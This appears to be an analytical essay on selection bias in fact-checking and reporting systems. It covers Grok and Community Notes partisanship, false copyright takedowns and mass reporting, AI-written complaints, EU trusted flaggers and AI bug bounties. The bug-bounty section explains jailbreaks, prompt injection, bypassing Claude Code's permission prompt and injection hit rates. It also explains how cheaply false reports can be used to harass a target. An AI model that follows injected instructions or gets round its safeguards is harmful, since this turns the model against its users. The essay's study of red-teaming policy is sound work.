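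Grok makes mistakes, so these figures are approximate. On 188 posts from an earlier period, it agreed with a professional fact-checker 58 percent of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59 percent). But when Wack and Warren had Perplexity, a rival AI search tool, check a sample, its judgements implied a true share of 50.2 percent. A request for a fact-check is weak evidence that anything is wrong with a post.

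This matters for anyone who ranks people by the number of requests they attract. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) introduced a public tracker of the posts that draw the most requests, and regards many requests as a good sign of viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. Wack and Warren's numbers only slightly support the link to viral misinformation. When they counted every request separately, which gives more weight to posts that many people questioned, the share that was true fell to 46.9 percent, so many heavily questioned posts must still have been accurate.

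Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, only 3.3 percent carried a displayed note. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts that users had questioned, but X's rules don't allow it to display such notes. Grok can therefore publicly confirm that an author was right when a user asks it to check a post, whereas a request for a note can lead only to a displayed note against the post or to no displayed note at all.

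### Does the skew come from the requesters or the posts?

Partisan users choose targets unevenly. In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) studied the public records of Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes. Users were more likely to write a negative evaluation of a tweet by someone from the other political side, and more likely to rate a note unhelpful if an opponent had written it. Their politics predicted these judgements better than the content did.

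Yet many of the flags were sound. MIT Sloan reports that professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the flagged tweets, and at least one of them also found the tweet misleading in 86 percent of cases. Requiring only one fact-checker to agree is a lenient standard, but the result suggests that partisans looked for their opponents' faults and often found real ones. Martel said that partisanship gives people a good incentive to check facts, but later warned that it may also undermine voluntary systems, where users choose what to check (Martel, 2024).

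Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed. Republicans wrote the posts that drew 60 percent of the proposed notes and 70 percent of the 19,569 notes that the algorithm rated helpful.

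Such a ratio could arise because Republicans post more misleading things, because note writers look harder at Republicans, or because more people see Republicans' posts. Renault and colleagues tested the second possibility by comparing how often notes succeeded. If Democrats had been writing groundless notes about Republicans, those notes should have failed more often, since success requires support from both sides. Instead, 10.4 percent of notes on Republicans' posts succeeded, against 6.8 percent of notes on Democrats' posts. People also wrote many weak notes about Democrats. Of the 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts, 13 succeeded.

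This is good evidence against bias in the notes themselves, but not against bias in which posts get them. Although the algorithm can reject a bad note on a Republican's post, it can't supply a missing note on a Democrat's. Suppose each party's supporters publish 100 misleading posts, and note writers correctly flag 30 by Republicans and 13 by Democrats. The ratio is again 2.3 to 1, although the two parties are equally misleading.

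To see whether Republicans simply post more, the researchers took a random sample of 474,394 posts and found that Democrats posted more. But people can only flag posts they see, so views would be a better measure than post counts. If Republicans' posts got more views on X in those years, they would have attracted more notes even if the same share of each party's posts were false.

Fact-check requests to Grok are useful evidence because they show who is asking. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed about 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity on X. Grok's requesters leaned Republican and Perplexity's leaned Democratic, but users from both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts. If hostility alone explained the requests, Republicans would have asked mostly about Democrats. Both bots were also more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate. Their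 ratings are imprecise, and they contradicted each other outright on 13.6 percent of the posts that both rated. Still, two companies' models and a cross-party panel of volunteers would be unlikely to err in the same direction by chance.

Both causes are probably at work. Partisans pick on opponents, and Republicans' posts on X in this period probably contained more falsehoods, but the factor of 2.3 doesn't measure how many more. Even among posts that users had requested notes for, Chuai and colleagues found that the most right-leaning authors had 11 percent higher odds of getting a note than the most left-leaning, after adjusting for GPT-4.1's estimate of how misleading the post was. That difference could come from bias among the note writers or from falsehoods that GPT-4.1 missed. To separate the causes properly, researchers would have to randomly sample equally visible posts from each party,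 including posts nobody had complained about, and check them all the same way.

### One reader with a detector

A single reader can start an automated check. *No One Has Run the AI Studies* (Saunders, 2026) describes two cases from August 2026, both involving professors. In one, the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann had used AI to shorten an essay against tariffs for the *Financial Times*. A freelance writer called the essay AI slop, and two days later the political scientist Brendan Nyhan posted screenshots from Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text a machine wrote, showing a score above 70 percent. The post had about 146,000 views by the end of the month. Hausmann had broken the newspaper's rule against using AI in the writing process, though he said he hadn't known about the rule. The newspaper added a note to the essay and began a review.

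Zvezdelina Stankova, who teaches mathematics at Berkeley, had used AI to edit an article in the *San Francisco Standard*. The article called for the University of California to bring back the SAT, an admissions test, partly because applicants now use AI to write their essays. The *Standard* allowed AI assistance as long as humans took responsibility for the article, so she had broken no rule. The student newspaper, the *Daily Californian*, still ran her text through the same detector and printed the score, 33 percent.

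Neither case looks like a false alarm, because both professors had used AI. There was also some reason to pick each of them, since a reader had complained about Hausmann's prose and Stankova was writing about other people's use of AI. But Saunders reports no scores for other contributors to the same opinion pages, so readers have no comparison group. A score also doesn't measure how good the argument is. Saunders, who discloses that he writes with AI, complains that people stopped discussing Stankova's argument about admissions.

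The journal *Organization Science* used the same detector differently, to score the abstracts of its own submissions. It found that submissions had risen 42 percent since ChatGPT appeared, with almost all of the growth in manuscripts that contained detectable AI text. The result shows readers what is normal at the journal, and the editors didn't need to embarrass any author to get it.

### How professional fact-checkers choose

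Professional fact-checkers faced complaints about how they chose what to check well before chatbots could check claims. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers lacked a sound method for choosing which statements to examine, so their tallies of true and false verdicts couldn't show which politician or party was more honest. Uscinski and Butler also objected that fact-checkers treated predictions and disputed claims about causes as if they were simple facts.

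Michelle Amazeen, a communication scholar, replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from a few poor examples, and that the main American fact-checking organisations largely agreed when they examined the same claim. This is a good answer to the charge that verdicts are arbitrary, but a weaker one on how claims are selected, because two organisations can agree about every claim they both check and still overlook the same other claims.

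Judging by their published verdicts, fact-checkers do seem to search for falsehoods. Wack and Warren cite a count in which only 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 percent of those by Snopes, another fact-checking site, gave a verdict of true or mostly true. Looking for falsehoods makes sense for journalists with limited time, since readers have little use for confirmation of something nobody doubted. But it means that a politician may tell the truth nearly all the time even if 70 percent of their checked statements are false.

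The evidence favours the fact-checkers on the narrower accusation of party bias. *Fact checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* counted how often fact-checkers examined each member of the US Congress from 2018 to 2021. Prominent members attracted more checks, but Republicans did not attract more than Democrats. Counts like these can't prove neutrality or bias. SynoSys' *Do Community Notes have a party preference?*, an analysis of German data, points out that heavier scrutiny of the right could reflect a real difference in what politicians say. The count for Congress also covers people rather than statements, so a fact-checker could examine both parties equally often and still pick the wildest claims from one side and routine ones from the other.

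## False and mass reports as a means of harassment

On many systems, a report can get a post, an account or a shop's page removed, sometimes before anyone has checked whether the report is true. In those cases, someone who wants to hurt a target doesn't need to find a real fault. By contrast, a critical note on X or a reply from Grok can embarrass the author of a post, but the post stays up.

### What a false report costs

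Reports take little effort to send. A platform that receives millions of them can't investigate each one, so its software may act on whether the sender filled in every box or on how many people complained. Neither is good evidence that a report is true. The target has to answer the report, and loses income or an audience while waiting.

Suppose a shop owner sends 100 false copyright notices about a rival's product pages, and each notice takes about 50 cents' worth of time. The search engine removes 30 of the pages for a week. Each page normally earns the rival $100 a week, and restoring a page takes half an hour of work at $40 an hour. Suppose also that one such reporter in 1,000 pays a $10,000 penalty.

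| Who bears it | Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Sending the notices | 100 × $0.50 | $50 |
| Reporter | Expected penalty | 1/1,000 × $10,000 | $10 |
| Target | Lost profit | 30 × $100 | $3,000 |
| Target | Answering | 30 × $20 | $600 |

The reporter spends $60 on average and the target loses $3,600. If G is what the reporter gains, C the cost of sending, s the chance of a penalty and F its size, the attack pays whenever

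G > C + s·F

If the reporter gains a tenth of the rival's lost profit, G is $300, and the attack stays profitable until the chance of a penalty rises from one in 1,000 to one in 40. A reporter who acts from spite or for a political cause may accept a higher risk.

If the search engine asked the rival to comment on each of the 100 false notices before rejecting them all, the rival would still lose $2,000 worth of time.

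An attacker also benefits from sending many reports when people review them. If reviewers wrongly uphold one false report in 100 and judge 300 reports about the same account independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. A platform can reduce this to 1 percent by merging the 300 reports into a single case.

### False copyright notices

Much of the evidence comes from American copyright law. Under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner can send an online service a notice asking it to remove infringing material. A service that acts quickly on proper notices is protected from damages for what its users post. Ignoring a true notice is therefore much riskier for the service than obeying a false one.

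*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) analyzes a random sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests that a public archive received over six months. Most concerned Google's web search. Nearly 30 percent of the requests were of questionable validity. One in 25 targeted material that didn't match the work it had supposedly copied, which implies about 4.5 million such requests in the full set.

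All the requests in this sample appeared to come from automated systems, and some of the errors look like carelessness. Some senders' software kept targeting websites that had already closed. A separate sample of notices about Google's image search came mostly from individuals and small businesses, and 70 percent of the notices in it raised serious questions. One person had sent 53 percent of them, and Urban and colleagues thought all of that person's notices were probably invalid. If so, a little over a third of everyone else's were doubtful too.

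Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* fairly objected that the 30 percent describes notices sent mostly to Google, so nobody should quote it as the rate for all takedown notices. Google helped pay for the study, though the researchers disclosed this and wrote that no funder saw the results before release. A "questionable" notice is also not necessarily false. One notice in 14 raised a question of fair use, the exception that covers uses such as criticism and parody, and a court might have sided with some of those senders.

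In its *Complaint* (2023), filed in a federal court in California, Google accused two people in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, of using at least 65 accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them pages of rival T-shirt sellers. They claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift, and on some forms they gave their company's name as "TESTTT" or "this is funny game". Many of the notices still led to removals. Google explained that a notice with all the elements the law requires will probably lead to removal, and that it often has to rely on what senders declare because it gets requests against more than 600 million addresses a year.

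One Google advertiser and its sellers lost over $5 million in revenue after notices targeted more than 35,000 of its pages between August and December 2022. That is about $140 per page, and adding a page to a notice takes seconds. Google estimated its own loss from the attack at $2 million to $3 million, so it also had a financial reason to want the abuse to stop.

### Mass reporting on Facebook

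In mass reporting, a group coordinates false reports about someone to silence them. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) described a network in Vietnam that Meta had removed. Its members filed hundreds, sometimes thousands, of false complaints against activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government. They mainly used authentic and duplicate accounts, so a rule against fake accounts would have missed some of them.

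*Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022) describes about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages in Indonesia that worked together to report people for hate speech, terrorism and bullying. Most of the targets were Indonesians, primarily in the Wahhabi Muslim community. Members sometimes created a fake account in a real person's name to report that person for impersonation. *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (JURIST, 2023) describes a network in Bolivia, linked to the government and its party, that combined fake accounts with mass reporting of opposition figures. Activists can also report people to governments, for example by giving officials lists of names, and the consequences for those people may be much more serious than losing an account.

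Meta's evidence shows that such campaigns exist, but not how often they work. Gleicher and Nimmo and colleagues don't give the share of false reports that led to a removal, and Meta can only describe the networks it caught. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has sections on fraud, influence operations, terrorism and spyware but none on mass reporting. The practice may have become rarer, or Meta may be writing about other things.

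### AI-written complaints

With language models, people can write long, formal complaints with very little effort. They can also have each one worded differently, which makes it harder for a platform to spot and merge copies. Recent figures come mainly from bodies that settle disputes, several of which report sharp rises.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54 percent. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that the office attributed the jump partly to AI tools that suggest the ombudsman to people looking for help. Inquiries rose by only 19 percent, to 492, so most of the extra complaints probably didn't lead to one. According to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*, Australia's financial complaints authority said it received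 more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 percent, and was seeing more use of AI. In New Zealand, FSCL, a financial disputes scheme, investigated 49 percent more disputes in its latest reporting year and named AI and people's money troubles among the causes.

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service estimated from a small early sample that AI had probably contributed to up to 35 percent of the replies to its initial assessments. Regulation Tomorrow reports that poor or excessive use of AI can take up a disproportionate amount of caseworkers' time, because they have to check what it wrote. CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* describes the same difficulty in schools, where senior teachers have to answer long letters from parents that are confident but wrong about the law.

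These figures show more complaints and more work, but not more false complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service thinks AI can particularly help vulnerable people and those who struggle to express themselves in writing. *Generative complaints* makes a similar point about ordinary citizens with grievances against companies and public authorities. But even a large increase in honest complaints makes false ones more dangerous, because staff have less time to check each complaint.

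### Penalties for knowing lies

A law or a platform can make false reports more expensive to send, less likely to work, or less harmful to the target. Section 512(f) of the American copyright statute takes the first approach. A person who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation that something infringes copyright is liable for the resulting damage and legal costs.

Google relied partly on this section of the DMCA in its lawsuit. The defendants never responded, so the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a default judgment in September 2024 (*Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, 2024), and Google's allegations were never tested at trial. According to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*, Google asked only for the abuse to stop, not for money. Even a company with Google's resources had spent most of a year on the case, and the two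 defendants still didn't have to pay for more than 117,000 false claims. Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) complains that the section "has no real teeth".

The word "knowingly" also exempts careless senders from liability, such as a company whose software matched the wrong file. Senders must swear under penalty of perjury that they may act for the copyright owner, but not that the material infringes. Urban and colleagues proposed extending the oath to the infringement claim, increasing the penalties, and lowering the standard of proof for targets.

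Such reforms would deter some abuse, but they could also scare off honest people. Google already warns on its form that one company paid more than $100,000 in costs and fees after it targeted content protected by fair use, and suggests that anyone unsure contact a lawyer first. A photographer who would gain $200 from getting a stolen picture removed, but fears a 1 in 100 chance of a $100,000 bill, has reason to keep quiet. The fear is exaggerated, because an honest mistake isn't a knowing lie, but a lawyer to explain this might cost more than $200. A person who reports under a false name from abroad has much less to fear. Limiting the heavier penalties to people who send hundreds of false notices would spare the photographer, but it wouldn't help to find those who hide their identity.

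### Suspending people who send bad reports

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them. The same rule covers people who frequently make unfounded complaints about the platform's decisions, such as appeals against a removal.

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* summarises what the largest platforms reported for the second half of 2025. They imposed 438 suspensions for unfounded reports and 1,654,304 for unfounded complaints. YouTube imposed 1,516,915 of the suspensions for complaints. Platforms therefore use the rule almost entirely against people who complain about decisions, including some who may have lost posts to false reports. Many of the complaints were surely unfounded, but the platforms themselves decided which ones were.

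The figure may be only 438 because few people repeatedly send junk reports, because platforms rarely look for them, or because offenders switch accounts before a warning takes effect, as someone with 65 accounts easily could. Stricter enforcement would also harm some people who report real abuse. A woman who reports all 200 abusive messages she gets in a week will look like someone who misuses the reporting system if moderators don't understand the slang and reject most of her reports. The warning and the word "manifestly" give her some protection, provided that a person reads her case before the platform stops processing her reports.

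### Trusted flaggers and who appoints them

Under Article 22, a regulator in each EU country appoints organisations with recognised expertise as trusted flaggers. Platforms must deal with their notices first, but still have to decide for themselves whether the material is illegal. There were 90 trusted flaggers by November 2026, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). They include child protection hotlines, consumer groups, fact-checkers, anti-piracy firms and a few financial supervisors.

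Some flaggers with official status appear to be very accurate. Platforms removed 97 percent of the 29,640 items that the French organisation Point de Contact reported in 2025, according to Better Internet for Kids. But a high removal rate is imperfect evidence of accuracy, because a platform may defer to a flagger's official status.

That deference makes the appointments controversial. The European Conservative, which is hostile to the Digital Services Act, objects that governments appoint the organisations whose complaints come first. One German flagger, REspect!, also passes reports straight to the federal police, which the Act doesn't require. Euronews (2025) quotes the Christian Democrat Saskia Ludwig, who grew up in East Germany and finds such reporting alarming. In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country. According to Hussein, it accused them of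 leading efforts to make American firms censor American viewpoints. Two of the five run HateAid, another German flagger, and TRT World reports that the department targeted them for that role. A hostile government can therefore use an official list of complainants to choose whom to punish.

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor public posts about borders and migration and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order removals. Yet the Commission's own draft guidelines, published in May, advise against giving the status to authorities that can issue such orders, because platforms may not be able to tell a notice from an order. *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat* (Gullo, 2026) reports that 28 rights groups want the proposal withdrawn.

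Frontex would request orders rather than issue them, so the plan may comply with the wording of the guidelines. The groups still have the better argument, because a platform has little reason to refuse a notice if it expects an order to follow. The monitoring would also cover content related to disinformation, and false statements about migration are often legal.

Trusted flaggers so far submit only about 0.1 percent of the notices that very large platforms receive (Euroconsumers, 2026), so they can't be delaying other people's reports by much. Honest complainants are harmed more by having no trusted flagger to turn to. In *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed trusted flaggers and recommended standards that account for their limited resources. Groups without money may never apply for trusted flagger status, and the people they help then wait in the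 ordinary queue.

### Weighting reporters by past accuracy

A platform can also give more weight to anyone whose earlier reports were right. X does something like this when it raises or lowers the number of notes a user may request, and Urban and colleagues recommended filters that pick out questionable senders. A simple version would start everyone with an imaginary record of 3 correct reports out of 10, so that

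weight = (3 + correct reports) / (10 + all reports)

A newcomer has a weight of 0.30, and someone with 45 correct reports out of 50 has 0.80. This makes a single false reporter less dangerous without ignoring anyone's reports completely. But if the platform adds the weights together, ten new accounts count for more than three reporters with that record. An attacker can also earn a weight of 0.80 by correctly reporting 25 pieces of obvious spam, and then use it against a target. Older accounts are also for sale. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan that it believes someone was storing to sell once they had aged, though it didn't connect them with false reporting.

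An honest person who reports one serious threat in a lifetime gets the newcomer's weight of 0.30. People whose language the moderators read badly would get even lower weights, because a report counts as correct only when the platform agrees with it. Using the weights only to decide which reports a person reads first is safer than letting them influence removal. The platform should also fully review a random sample of reports from low-weight users to find out whether the weights are wrong.

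### Appeals

An appeal limits the damage after a false report has worked. Under the American copyright statute, the target can send a counter-notice asking the service to restore the material. Urban and colleagues found no counter-notices in their samples, and services told them that the procedure was impractical. After a counter-notice, the material stays down for another ten days, which is a long time for a shop during the December shopping season. The target must also give a name and address, which the service passes on to the person who complained. If that person is a harasser who doesn't yet know where the target lives, revealing the address may do more harm than losing the page.

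The counter-notice procedure can also defeat honest complainants. Once a counter-notice arrives, the copyright owner generally has to sue to keep the material down, so a photographer who can't afford a lawsuit can lose to a pirate who lies in the counter-notice.

European users appeal far more often. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reported outcomes for 45.3 million internal complaints, and in 39 percent of them they reversed the original decision at least in part. People mostly contest decisions they think are wrong, so this isn't the platforms' overall error rate. After an internal complaint, users can go to an independent body, and these bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5 percent of the 7,770 disputes they decided. But users brought only 14,989 such disputes in those six months, so for most people the platform's decision is final.

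Some of these bodies also let honest reporters appeal. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), for example, lists disputes about harmful posts that a platform left up as well as posts that it removed. The European Commission has also secured commitments from Meta to make both reporting and appealing easier on Facebook and Instagram, as its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* explains. Simpler forms will make false reports slightly easier to send, but a clumsy form probably never did much to deter a group prepared to file thousands of them.

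## Who decides which AI systems and software are tested, and for what

A shop owner can't choose who reports the shop to a search engine, or what for. A software company that invites strangers to look for flaws has more control, because it writes the rules and pays the rewards.

### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws. The company lists the websites, apps and programs that people may test (the assets "in scope") and the kinds of flaw it won't pay for. A researcher who finds a flaw in one of these assets sends a report with the steps for repeating the attack. The company's staff try to reproduce the attack, judge how serious the flaw is and pay accordingly.

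The company usually also offers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, even if the intruder means well, so the scope affects both what researchers can earn and what they can safely test.

In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, posted rules on the bounty platform HackerOne that set which tests its bounty programme covers. Every report needs a working demonstration. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. It excludes physical break-ins, attacks that overload its service, and attempts to trick its employees. These exclusions are sensible, since no company wants hundreds of strangers phoning its staff to try to get passwords. But real attackers do make such calls, so a year with few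 bounty reports is no evidence that the staff would resist them.

Anthropic also decides what counts as a flaw. Its programming agent, Claude Code, can be set to edit files without asking. If another program on the computer then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility. Anthropic was rebuilding the prompt that asks users for permission before Claude Code runs a command, and warned that it would probably close new reports about bypassing the prompt as duplicates. The warning was fair, but it gave researchers a reason to look elsewhere while the weakness remained. Researchers may not disclose a flaw until Anthropic gives them written permission.

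### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for

AI products have weaknesses that older bounties didn't cover. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model does something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads them follows them.

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems, alongside its older one for security (OpenAI, 2026). Google has a separate programme for its AI products. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the top reward at $30,000 and reports that Google had already paid over $430,000 for flaws in these products.

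| Programme | Open to | Pays for | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | The public, by application | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's own secrets, ways around account controls | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | Vetted researchers | One prompt that defeats the safeguards on a set of dangerous biology questions | Other subjects |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Researchers outside countries under US sanctions | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations |
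| Google, AI products | The public | Security flaws, such as attacks that make Gemini act against its user | Jailbreaks and other problems with content |

All three companies exclude jailbreaks from their general bounties, and they have some good reasons. Many jailbreaks only produce rude language or facts that anyone could find with a search engine, and a company can't fix a model's judgement as neatly as a line of code. But the exclusion means most people can't be paid for showing that a model gives dangerous help. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. A researcher who found that a chatbot feeds its users' delusions would need such an exception to qualify for a bounty.

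Companies pay for jailbreaks in private programmes, on subjects they pick. For its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI invited trusted testers and reviewed applications from others. It offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five of the company's biology questions. OpenAI (2026) has since made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. Anthropic similarly offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that defeated a safety system it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later round, for an updated system that the company needed in order to meet its own safety standard.

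Testers in the GPT-5.5 programme had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and all findings. Nobody should publish a working method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot, but the agreement also covers harmless facts that would help outsiders judge the model, such as how long a tester needed to get past its safeguards.

A threshold can also exclude a serious flaw. OpenAI rewards a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time, which spares staff from investigating flukes. But an attacker who sends an injection that works 20 percent of the time to 10,000 people's agents would hijack about 2,000.

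Companies can change the scope of their bug bounties at any time. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that Google had temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its bounty for open-source software.

### Testing without an invitation

People can usually reach a commercial model only through an account, and the terms of service typically forbid them to bypass its safeguards. A safety tester often has to do just that. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that such terms deter honest researchers, who fear lawsuits or the loss of their accounts. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

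Longpre and colleagues asked developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers from account suspensions. Developers could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal. Some companies already grant selected researchers special access, but Longpre and colleagues thought this a poor substitute because it lets a company choose who scrutinises it.

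Terms like these can deter researchers even if a company never enforces them. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on one account may decide to study a more tolerant company's model. Researchers then publish fewer flaws in the stricter company's model, so it may look safer than it is.

Developers can't allow all testing, because someone who wants a recipe for poison can call it research. A safe harbour could protect only people who report what they find and do no harm with it. That would cover most honest testers, but during a test the company often couldn't tell them apart from someone who wants the recipe to do harm. Independent vetting helps with this, though it slows down researchers who find a flaw by accident.

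Anthropic's HackerOne rules include a safe harbour for people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Anthropic generally presumes good faith in people who follow them. Still, Anthropic is judging the person behind a finding that it may have reason to dislike. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, which go to a separate email address, so someone who jailbreaks Claude can't be sure that the safe harbour applies.

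*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper by Longpre and a larger group, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a way to send each report to every developer it might concern. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so sharing reports would get more models fixed. It would also stop one company from hiding a flaw by ruling it out of scope.

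### Why curl stopped paying

Anyone can download open-source software and test it without an account, so its maintainers have much less control over who does so. curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs in billions of devices, shows how this affects maintainers when testing becomes easy.

curl used to pay for reports of vulnerabilities. Language models then made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. According to the Linux news site LWN, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, first made people declare whether they had used AI. After three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He tried banning offenders, who could open a new account the next day, and then shaming them in public, which helped a little. In January 2026 the project ended its bounty.

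The curl project also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, where its programmers work on the code. Stenberg (2026) called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again*, and the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks people to explain problems briefly and in their own voice.

The invented reports went away, but the total number of reports rose. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that their quality was higher than ever. By October, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), fake reports had been practically gone since spring, and people had used AI for every one of the hundreds of recent reports. It's hard to know how much ending the bounty improved the quality, because the models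 also improved over the same months. But the number of accurate reports shows that plenty of people will search for flaws without being paid.

The maintainers can't ignore these reports, since many describe real problems. They can't even dismiss all the trivial ones, because if curl refuses to list a genuine vulnerability in the international catalogue, someone else can get it listed on appeal. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that from 26 October people should report less serious flaws publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help to assess them. That gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a minor flaw, but Stenberg accepted the risk because the maintainers were close to exhaustion.

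Shortly afterwards, curl volunteered for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November the team received a single email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, but considered 36 ordinary bugs and three not bugs at all. For the remaining report, the scanner suggested a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

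41 of the 45 reports described a real problem, but only 11 percent described a vulnerability by curl's definition. The team had recently tightened that definition, which lowered the figure.

Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Leaving would stop Anthropic's emails but not the testing. He thought other people with AI tools would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately if curl hadn't asked for the scan.

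### Employers who decide whether a law covers them

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to get certain hiring software audited for bias and defines the audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must commission an audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the software.

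The employer picks the auditor, who calculates impact ratios. These compare how often the software favours different groups. If it advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the women's ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. The required calculation covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit could find no problem with software that turns away most applicants over 50. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city leaves much to the auditor, including how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect.

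Employers also judge whether they need an audit. Under New York City's rules, software is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that several companies put their audits aside after the city finalized this definition in April 2023, because they thought people were involved enough in their decisions.

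Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications. The software effectively rejects the other 950 applicants by itself, though the employer may sincerely believe that the recruiter makes the decision. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the law covers this, and the employer has an incentive to hire one who says it doesn't.

Few audits have appeared. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 the notice for candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these numbers, because outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing broke the law, doesn't use such software, or decided that its software isn't covered.

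The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a technology vendor's blog post, reports two complaints in that period. Applicants rarely know how software ranked them, so they have little basis for a complaint. Those who try to complain may not get through. The comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's hotline, and nine never reached the department in charge. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, mention one caller who was told to complain to the employer.

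The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department's reviewers had not consulted the city's own technology office, which could have helped them.

The 32 companies reviewed came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of companies that had published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells such audits. A company that had published nothing could not be selected. An employer therefore ran a greater risk of review by publishing a flawed audit than by deciding that the law didn't apply to it, although either can bring a fine of up to $1,500 a day.

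The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, but it refused to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread violations. The second reason is weak, since a department that gets two complaints and loses most of its calls would see little evidence whether or not violations were widespread.

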